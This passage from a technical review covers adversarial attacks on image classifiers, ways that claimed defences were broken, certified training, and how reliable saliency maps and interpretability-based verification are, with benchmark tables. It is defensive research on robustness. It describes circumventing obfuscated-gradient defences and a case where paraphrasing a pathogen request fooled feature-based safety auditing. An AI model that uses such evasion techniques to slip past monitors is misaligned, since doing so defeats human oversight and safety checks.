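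FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker can read the network's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or attack a different network and hope the adversarial examples transfer to the target. Huang and colleagues report that they often do, even between networks with different structures and training data.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Madry and colleagues expressed it in 2017 as a minimum over a maximum:

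θ* = argmin over θ of E[ max over δ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

E is the average over the training examples, and θ stands for all the weights and biases. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any permitted change δ can cause, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce it. (The first formula that Huang and colleagues print for adversarial training has no inner maximum and is the same as the formula for ordinary training. Their second one is correct.)

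Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. With ten PGD steps, each training example needs about ten extra passes through the network. Training also reduces an underestimate of the worst loss, so a network can learn to resist PGD and still have adversarial examples that PGD misses.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

Some defences stop gradient attacks without making the network more robust. Suppose a designer rounds both inputs of the example network to the nearest tenth before passing them to the network. Small changes to (0.6, 0.4) now have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original input for any ε. But any x₂ below 0.15 rounds to 0.1 or less and still produces B, so the nearest adversarial examples are as close as before.

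Athalye and colleagues call this effect "obfuscated gradients" and describe three forms. Gradients can be missing or wrong, as with rounding. They can be random if the defence randomly changes the input or the network. They can also shrink to nothing or grow out of control if the defence runs a long loop of computations before classifying.

An attacker can get around each form. To attack the rounded network, the attacker runs it normally but calculates the gradient as if the rounding were absent. That gradient points towards lower x₂, and a step of 0.26 again produces B. To attack a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The attacker can replace a long loop with a simpler approximation when calculating the gradient, or search over a different set of variables.

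Athalye and colleagues also warn that an evaluation is suspect if single-step attacks work better than many-step ones, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, if larger changes do not raise the success rate, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. The rounded network shows the last of these signs. In the square of radius 0.3 around (0.6, 0.4), one random point in twelve gives B, but FGSM finds none.

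They then examined nine techniques from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. The last column of the table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Technique | How it works | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD attacks | No | 47% |
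| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made against an earlier network | No | 15% |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Yes | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Yes | 0% |
| Random resizing | Rescales the picture and adds a border at random | Yes | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Yes | 0% |
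| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances between neighbouring inputs | Yes | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards likelier ones with a generative model | Yes | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a similar generated one | Yes | 55% |

The datasets and distances vary, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the techniques. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. They could not refute the claims for the two forms of adversarial training, although the claim for the cascade version was modest.

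Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made a network less robust than adversarial training alone. The encoding's designers reported 80 per cent accuracy for the combination under their own attack. Under the new attack, its accuracy fell to 30 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist stronger ones.

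### How the Huang survey treats the nine

Athalye and colleagues posted their paper in February 2018, ten months before the first version of the Huang survey and more than two years before the last. The final version of the survey describes all nine techniques but does not include the paper in its reference list.

Because of this omission, the survey gives readers the designers' claims about the seven techniques with obfuscated gradients but not the rebuttal. Huang and colleagues repeat the claim that random resizing makes a network much more robust, especially against iterative attacks, even though attacks of that kind had reduced its accuracy to zero. They also write that the paper on thermometer encoding "demonstrates" that combining it with adversarial training can improve robustness.

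Huang and colleagues warn readers in general terms that attack and defence are in an "arm-race", and that attacks have broken most defences against white-box attackers. They name four examples, including defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of the first. However, when they later describe defensive distillation, they say only that the second network is more robust than the original. The reference list contains the distillation paper twice, under two labels, so even a careful reader could miss that the broken defence and the recommended one are the same.

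None of this undermines the survey's framework, in which attacks and defences cannot certify a network directly. The history of the nine techniques is good evidence for that position. But it also makes it unsafe to pick a defence from the survey's chapter on defences without checking how that defence has held up against later attacks.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Athalye and colleagues recommended that designers state testable claims, such as 90 per cent accuracy for L∞ changes up to 0.031 against an attacker with full access. They also asked for adaptive attacks, which an attacker builds after the defence is final, knowing fully how it works. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

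Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, though almost all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have ended at an image the model still labelled correctly. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

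Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This complicates certification, because an authority would like a fixed procedure to apply to every maker, but a designer can learn to pass a fixed attack, perhaps without intending to.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers introduced in the paper of the same name, tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Its rules restrict defences that use randomness or optimisation loops, because these often hinder gradient attacks without making the classifier more robust. The organisers also flag results that look unreliable. They invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that designers don't simply fit their defences to AutoAttack.

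These extra attacks matter. The table gives three entries for CIFAR-10, where each colour value may change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy under any known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, which simplifies a network's internal signals | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE, which adds a block based on differential equations | 71.28% | 64.20% |
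| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in a layer | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The last of these was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. They reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16 per cent.

MeanSparse would lead the leaderboard if only AutoAttack were used, but when the tailored attack is included, it ranks second, behind the network it was built on. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still names MeanSparse as the most robust model because that comparison uses only AutoAttack results.

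### Training for a proof

Certified training replaces the inner maximum with an overestimate of the worst loss, computed from the same kinds of bounds that verifiers use, whereas adversarial training uses an underestimate. With two labels, a common loss is J = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin of the correct label. The table shows this loss for the example network at (0.6, 0.4) with a permitted distance of 0.2.

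| Source of the margin | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| PGD attack | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Linear bounds | 0 | 0.69 |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.3 | 0.85 |

The true worst loss is 0.64, which the attack happens to find here. The true worst loss can never be higher than the interval figure, so training that pushes this figure down also lowers the limit on the true worst loss. The network also becomes easier to verify, because this training tends to produce weights that keep the intervals narrow.

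Wong and Kolter developed an influential early method, which appeared in 2018 and used a convex relaxation. It replaces the bent graph of each undecided ReLU with a triangle. For the second unit of the example network, with total z = x₁ − x₂, the triangle is

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 0.75z + 0.15

Linear programming over such triangles gives a lower bound on the margin. Solving a linear program for every training example would take too long, but any valid solution to the program's "dual" problem also gives a correct bound. Wong and Kolter found a way to compute such a solution with a procedure much like an ordinary backward pass. They trained an MNIST classifier whose error was provably below 5.8 per cent for every L∞ change up to 0.1.

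That figure is out of date. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report a certified accuracy of 98.53 per cent at the same distance, which is equivalent to a provable error of 1.47 per cent. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness.

Interval arithmetic gives much looser bounds than Wong and Kolter's triangle relaxation, yet networks trained with it surprisingly end up with better certified accuracy. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to the smoothness of the interval loss. Tighter bounds can jump as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to reduce.

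Huang and colleagues describe a method by Gowal and colleagues that adds an interval loss to the ordinary one:

κ × J(original input) + (1 − κ) × J(interval bounds)

Current methods replace the first part with the loss under attack:

(1 − α) × J(attack) + α × J(interval bounds)

This mixture lies between an underestimate and an overestimate, so a low value is not a proof. The proof comes from a verifier that checks each test image after training. Even with a pure interval loss, the guarantee would cover only the training images, and new images would still need to be checked.

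Melis and colleagues change the attack part. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially, then train a new network to give attacked images the same probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. The results are sensitive to the weight α, which they varied between 0.0005 and 0.05 on the TinyImageNet dataset. Lowering α raised ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once α was too low.

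### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy in 2026

The next table compares networks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 8/255. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images, and a dash means the sources give no figure.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% | – |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues (RobustBench) | 87.14% | 44.04% | – |
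| First place on the leaderboard (RobustBench) | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| Adversarially trained teacher (De Palma) | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Certified student of that teacher (De Palma) | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| Certified network (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet (Melis and colleagues) | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the figures in the last two columns, because a proof can only underestimate it and an attack can only overestimate it. For the certified network of Melis and colleagues, it is between 35.84 and 36.69 per cent, a gap of 85 images in 10,000. On MNIST at distance 0.1, the gap is two images. An authority could rely on figures like these without knowing how good the attack was.

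De Palma's teacher network has a much wider bracket, from 0 to 41.62 per cent. The verifier had up to ten minutes for each of the first 500 test images and could not certify one. The network is probably far more robust than that. It withstood AutoAttack better than its certified student did, but training had done nothing to make it easy to verify. (De Palma's certified figures for both networks cover only those 500 images.)

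A maker who wants robustness would therefore choose a different network from a maker who wants proof. The network in first place used 300 million synthetic images in training and keeps about twice as much accuracy under attack as the certified ones. It appeared in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. Surviving two years of public exposure is some evidence that it is robust, but other defences also survived public exposure until someone built the right attack.

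Certified networks also make many mistakes on ordinary images. A network that mislabels 46 of every 100 clean photographs is useless for perception, whatever its guarantee. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the table because its structure keeps its Lipschitz constant at or below 1, but its clean accuracy is only slightly better. Accuracy is higher for smaller changes. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues reach 79.21 per cent clean accuracy and 65.08 per cent certified accuracy. Accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma's method averages 28.62 per cent clean and 14.12 per cent certified, even though each colour value may change by only 1/255.

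Robustness without proof also reduces accuracy on clean images, and Bunzel argues that papers on defences usually obscure this loss by omitting a comparison with ordinary networks. The 98 robust models on this CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024, have clean accuracies averaging 12 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5 per cent. Part of that gap comes from older or smaller designs. The average gap is 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or similar structure, and 7.9 when only exact matches are counted. The top-ranked robust network makes about 6.3 errors per hundred clean images, compared with 0.5 for the best ordinary classifier. A carmaker would have to weigh those extra errors in everyday use against protection from attacks that may never happen.

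All these figures concern one distance measure. Athalye and colleagues note that training on L∞ attacks gives only limited robustness under other measures, and Huang and colleagues show a photograph of a car that a leading classifier labelled as a dog after a small rotation and shift. A certificate would therefore have to specify the kind of change it covers as well as the size.

Huang and colleagues also suggest using a verifier as a defence while the system runs. It would check whether each incoming image keeps the same label throughout the norm ball around it, and raise an alert if it could not prove this. An adversarial example lies within distance d of an original that the network labels differently. The ball around the altered image therefore contains the original, so no sound verifier would certify the altered image, and the check would raise an alert. But it would also raise an alert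 for every harmless image that the verifier can't certify. With De Palma's teacher network, that would have included every correctly labelled image among the first 500, after up to ten minutes' computation on each.

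## What does explaining a decision add to certification?

A proof of local robustness doesn't explain why the network gave its answer. Huang and colleagues therefore require explanation as well as certification. They want explanations for investigators and for people affected by a decision, such as loan applicants, who they think have a "right to explanation" under EU data protection law. A certifier might also want explanations, for example to check that a braking system responds to pedestrians rather than to incidental features of the training photographs. All these uses require the explanation to be accurate.

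### Three kinds of explanation

An instance-wise explanation concerns one decision. Formally, it is another representation of the input x, with no more numbers than x. In practice it is often a saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered most. Of the 29 entries in the survey's comparison of methods, 19 are of this kind.

A model explanation replaces the whole network f with a simpler model g₁(g₂(x)) whose output is close to f(x). The function g₂ turns the input into simpler features, and g₁, often a decision tree, predicts the output from them. The two formulas for the example network's margin, 2x₂ − 0.3 where x₁ is at least x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 0.3 elsewhere, are an exact model explanation. Every ReLU network has a description like this, with one linear formula for each on-off pattern of its units, but a description with billions of patterns would be unreadable. Some methods look for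 a short rule instead. For the example network, "x₂ is at least 0.3" guarantees the label A. The rule-finding method in the survey allows exceptions, as long as the label nearly always stays the same when the rule applies.

Information-flow explanations describe training by tracking how much each layer's output reveals about the input and about the correct answer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested in 2017 that networks first gain both kinds of information and then shed information about the input, and that the second phase makes them work on new data. Huang and colleagues also report the main objection, which is that in an ordinary network, which adds no randomness, the information about the input is either constant or infinite and so cannot fall. Several groups have added noise to networks to get around this problem. Even a correct account of training would be of little use to an investigator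 who wants to know why a car braked.

### What makes an explanation valid?

These definitions hardly restrict what an explanation may contain. A photograph with one pixel deleted would count as an instance-wise explanation of itself. The survey's definition of validity has to separate good explanations from bad ones, and it relies on human judgement. People give each explanation e of an input x a score eval_H(x, e) between 0 and 1, and an explanation is valid if

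eval_H(x, expl(f, x)) > 1 − ε

for some small ε. Huang and colleagues say that this ranking can be seen as the ground truth, although it is hard to approximate.

However, the people who score an explanation see only the input and the explanation, not what the network computed. Suppose a network diagnoses lung disease from a hospital's watermark on the X-ray. A doctor would probably prefer a map that highlights the lungs to one that highlights the watermark. The false explanation would then count as valid instead of the true one, which should stop the network from being certified.

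### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Many instance-wise methods give each input number a share of the credit for the output, called an attribution. The simplest uses the gradient of the output. Integrated gradients instead compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black picture, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

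The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the example network, x₁ is at least x₂ everywhere on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (0.6, 0.4), so the gradient there is always 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 0.6 × 0 = 0 to x₁ and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to x₂. The total equals the rise in the margin from −0.3 to 0.5.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For n inputs, the share of input i is

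φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. Huang and colleagues' version has the wrong weights and requires the factorial of −1 when all inputs are present. With two inputs, the formula averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. Raising x₁ from 0 to 0.6 adds nothing to the margin while x₂ is 0, but adds 0.4 once x₂ is 0.4, so the average contribution of x₁ is 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.6 for x₂.

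The table adds a second input, (0.3, 0.5), where the margin is also 0.5.

| Method | x₁ at (0.6, 0.4) | x₂ at (0.6, 0.4) | x₁ at (0.3, 0.5) | x₂ at (0.3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 0 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

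At (0.6, 0.4) a small change to x₁ has no effect, while at (0.3, 0.5) it has as much effect as a change to x₂. An explanation of one decision therefore does not describe the whole function. The methods also disagree about the same decision, and a different baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution. The figures are all calculated correctly, but they measure slightly different things, and someone who looks only at a coloured map may not know which one it shows.

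### Maps that do not depend on the network

An explanation of a network should at least change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network has learned nothing about how pictures relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

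Plain gradients and GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The signs of its attributions became scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the bird in the photograph was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. This is because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible in the map.

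The example network shows how guided backpropagation can go wrong. The method calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. The second hidden unit enters the margin with a weight of −1, so the method discards its contribution and gives both inputs a weight of 1 everywhere. At (0.6, 0.4), x₁ has no local effect, so its weight of 1 is wrong. Changing the unit's weight from −1 to −5 would produce the same map.

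The final version of the survey describes guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM without mentioning these failures. It does not cite the work of Adebayo and colleagues, which appeared two months before the survey's first version. The failed maps might even do well by the survey's definition of validity, since they trace objects neatly.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the data. Its experiments used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object and gave a different map for a random network. An authority would therefore have to run the tests on the maker's own network and data. Passing is also not enough, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

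### What an attribution allows people to conclude

People usually consult attributions to predict what would happen if something changed. A rejected applicant wants to know if a higher credit score would help, and a certifier wants to know if a watermark affects a diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with an input or that it falls. They measure the probability that a user who sees only the attributions recognises each hypothesis when it is true. The two probabilities add up to 1 for a user who guesses at random and 2 for a user who is always right.

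Their theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as integrated gradients and the common Shapley method SHAP. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. For such methods, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a total above 1 if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. This is because a network can behave in almost any way between the baseline and the neighbourhood of x, and that behaviour can shift the attributions to any value without affecting what happens near x.

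In the example network, integrated gradients gives x₁ zero credit at (0.6, 0.4), yet lowering x₁ to 0 cuts the margin from 0.5 to 0.1. With the baseline (1, 1), it gives x₂ a credit of −1.2, although raising x₂ increases the margin. Such mistakes matter in practice, as in a study of clinical trials, quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues, that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

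The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so attributions may still be useful for a particular network. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that complete and linear methods could fail in practice on eight standard datasets. They recommend stating the question exactly and running the model many times on altered inputs. To find out whether x₁ matters at (0.6, 0.4), a user can try several values of x₁ and see how the margin changes. For very small changes, the plain gradient is enough.

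*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit, and the proof has been checked in the language Lean. When inputs are correlated, equally good models can rely on different inputs, so no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper offers regulators a template for disclosing how unstable a ranking is.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

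Another way to judge explanations is by "simulatability", or how well someone can predict a model's outputs using them. *ConSim* (2025) divides such an experiment into three phases. A participant first reads about the task and perhaps a general explanation of the model, then studies examples with the model's answers and local explanations, and finally predicts the model's answers on new examples. The score is the share of correct predictions.

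This measure improves on asking people which explanation they prefer, because a convincing but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. Suppose someone learns that x₂ receives all the credit at (0.6, 0.4) and concludes that the margin is always 2x₂ − 0.3. They would then predict A at (0.1, 0.18), but the network outputs B.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that these models can bypass the explanations, since a model that can solve the task by itself may predict the right answers without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) helps with this problem by testing both people and language models before and after they see the explanations. The gain between the two tests measures what the explanations contributed.

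Results so far are modest. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that language models' accounts of themselves were inconsistent when the input changed, and Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped more in skill-based tasks than in knowledge-based ones. Yao and colleagues (2023) considered prediction too narrow a test and also measured whether explanations improved a model's answers when used in training or prompts. These studies mostly concern explanations in words, so they are weak evidence about whether a saliency map would help an engineer correct a pedestrian detector.

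### Explanations that a verifier can check

A formal explanation replaces human judgement with a proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a set of inputs a "sufficient explanation" if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the label, whatever values the other inputs take within a given region. Checking this guarantee is an ordinary verification query. The explanation is minimal if removing any input from the set would break the guarantee.

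At (0.6, 0.4), no change to x₁ alone makes the example network answer B, so x₂ is a sufficient explanation over the whole input range, while x₁ is not. In this precise sense, the decision depends on x₂, even though x₁ affects the margin.

A decision can have more than one minimal explanation. If only one input at (0.2, 0.35) varies by up to 0.15, the margin never falls below 0.1, but if both vary by that much, it can fall to −0.05. Fixing either x₁ or x₂ is therefore enough to guarantee the decision, so each is a minimal explanation on its own. The example also shows why a program cannot test each pixel separately and then let all the ones that seemed harmless vary together.

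The usual methods free one pixel or a small batch at a time, with a verification query for each. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from Airbus, uses linear bounds to calculate the most harm each pixel could do. It frees the least harmful pixels together, stopping before their combined harm could change the label, then recalculates the bounds and repeats. An exact verifier can then test the remaining pixels. The table compares *FAME* plus an exact verifier with VeriX+, the best earlier method, on networks that read digits and traffic signs. Pixel values may change by 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs.

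| Network | VeriX+ alone: pixels | VeriX+ alone: time | With FAME: pixels | With FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

The new method is faster or about as fast on all four networks, and gives smaller explanations on three. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10, although they had to rely on bounds alone.

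A list of 114 pixels is still hard to see as a reason. The list also depends on the chosen region. If the network is locally robust there, no pixel needs to be held fixed and the explanation is empty, so the averages in the table include only images where robustness fails. A certifier would therefore use these explanations mainly to get a partial guarantee where verification of the whole image has failed.

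### Shorter proofs through reverse engineering

The survey's methods mostly relate a network's outputs to its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability has the more ambitious aim of working out the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. For the example network, this might mean finding that the second unit cancels the effect of x₁ whenever x₁ is the larger input. With this fact, the proof of robustness needed only two short cases, while the method that only sampled the network had to examine 16 squares.

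Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 of them to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and a single attention head, which weights the numbers in the sequence. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to these weights, so the model usually outputs the largest.

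They devised 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy over all possible sequences. The obvious one runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences (about 16.8 million). A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on mixtures of them. The shortest proofs also use the discovered algorithm, for instance by treating all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst case for them.

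| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the discovered algorithm | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement for adding bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement addresses a weakness also found in interval arithmetic, which treats terms that share a variable as independent. Gross and colleagues reduce the resulting error by moving the shared variable's average effect from one term to the other.

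A bigger obstacle is what they call "structureless noise". Their account of the network is approximate, and each part leaves a small error that they cannot explain. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, although in the real network they mostly do not. In one case the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the true one, which made the bound worthless. In larger networks, such errors can build up over more layers.

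Proofs of this kind can also be used to grade explanations. Among strategies of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified account more closely, although the clearest of these trends explained only 41 per cent of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. Unlike the survey's human ranking, this test cannot give a high score to an explanation unrelated to the network.

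### Verified circuits and replacement networks

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate them with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers with one list of features. The paper tests its ideas on small language models, including one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The errors are still too large to give a meaningful bound on a whole model, but for one type of layer, the bounds within a single layer are informative.

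Others use verifiers to check explanations of a network's internals. A "circuit" is a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces a certain behaviour. In the example network, the first hidden unit alone gives the same margin as the full network everywhere within 0.1 of (0.3, 0.5), because the second unit is off there. This circuit fails within 0.2, because at (0.5, 0.3) it gives a margin of 0.5 while the full network gives 0.3.

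Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that a circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's throughout a region. On four small vision tasks, they compared this with the usual approach, which tests circuits on sampled inputs. Only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling were faithful throughout the region. All the verified circuits were, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. But finding a verified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

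For language models, researchers often read features from a replacement network, which imitates part of the model using units that are easier to interpret. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) show that these features can be fragile. When they replaced single words with synonyms, the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after (1 means no change) fell to 0.27 in the worst layer of one replacement network for GPT-2. In one example, the features made a paraphrased sentence about growing a pathogen appear to be about workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

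Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far a replacement network can differ from the part it imitates. Training with these bounds cut the verified gap by about 90 per cent in one layer of GPT-2. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features under a paraphrase. The replacement may not be the only cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes. Verifiers cannot yet trace the effect of a paraphrase through the whole model, so the bounds apply to one layer at a time.

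*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about the field. An analysis may find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others, and complex behaviour is hard to trace across a long output. The review describes a clear gap between such explanations and safety guarantees.

### Has interpretation supplied specifications?

Huang and colleagues hoped that interpretation would help testers design better coverage criteria and help verifiers find more specifications. The second hope matters more for certification because so few properties of perception networks have been stated precisely. The newer work has not fulfilled it. Gross and colleagues could prove something about accuracy because the correct answer, the largest of four numbers, was already well defined. Boumazouza and colleagues start from the requirement that a label stay constant.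 Hadad and colleagues and Ladner and Althoff do verify a new kind of property, agreement between an explanation and a network, but this agreement does not show whether the network behaves well.

Interpretation can still show engineers where a specification is missing. If an analyst discovers that a network uses the watermark on an X-ray, an engineer can require the diagnosis to stay the same whatever the watermark looks like, and a verifier or tester can check this. The requirement comes from medical knowledge, because even a perfectly faithful interpretation would show only that the network treats the watermark as a sign of disease, not that this is wrong.

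## Do these techniques add up to a safety claim about a whole system?

Proofs, tests, attacks and explanations give evidence about a network, often about its behaviour near a single input, but an authority has to approve a whole car or aircraft. Huang and colleagues say it might want to know, for example, that the system will operate correctly for the next 100 days with more than 99 per cent probability. They treat the step from low-level evidence to such a claim as an open problem on which research had only just begun.

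### What testing alone would take

Suppose the system has the same probability p of failing on any day, and the days are independent. The target then requires

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ > 0.99

so p must be below 0.0001005, or about 1 in 10,000. A system with exactly this failure rate would survive n days of testing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the real rate is lower, the maker needs a test so long that such a system would survive it only 5 per cent of the time:

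n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001005) ≈ 29,800

This is about 82 years without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,200 days, or 129 years.

A maker could run 1,000 copies for 30 days instead. But if the month is July in Sweden, none of the copies will drive in snow, so the days don't represent a year's driving. The days may not be independent either, because all the copies contain the same network and a new type of road sign could make them all fail at once. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the system, so strictly the count starts again whenever the maker retrains the network.

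The requirement would be even stricter for a single component if every error caused a failure. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 864,000 a day, so the network could misread only about one picture in 8.6 billion. Real systems tolerate most isolated errors, so the rest of the design matters as much as the network's error rate.

### Counting what the maker already knows

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, tried to shorten the wait. Two of them, Xiaowei Huang and James Sharp, had also co-written the survey. Their method is a form of Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a "prior", a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. A complete prior can smuggle in optimism that nobody has justified. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for only a partial statement,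 such as

Pr(p ≤ ε) = θ

The assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε. The method uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction among all those that fit this statement.

Applied to the 100-day target with ε at 1 in 20,000 per day, the method gives these results:

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free days needed | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 730 | 2 |
| 50% | about 5,460 | 15 |

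The claim differs slightly from the one in the testing calculation because it averages over the assessor's uncertainty about the failure rate. The saving is still very large, and it comes entirely from the prior. If ε were 1 in 5,000, no amount of failure-free operation would be enough, because the worst case would always include a system that fails at exactly that rate.

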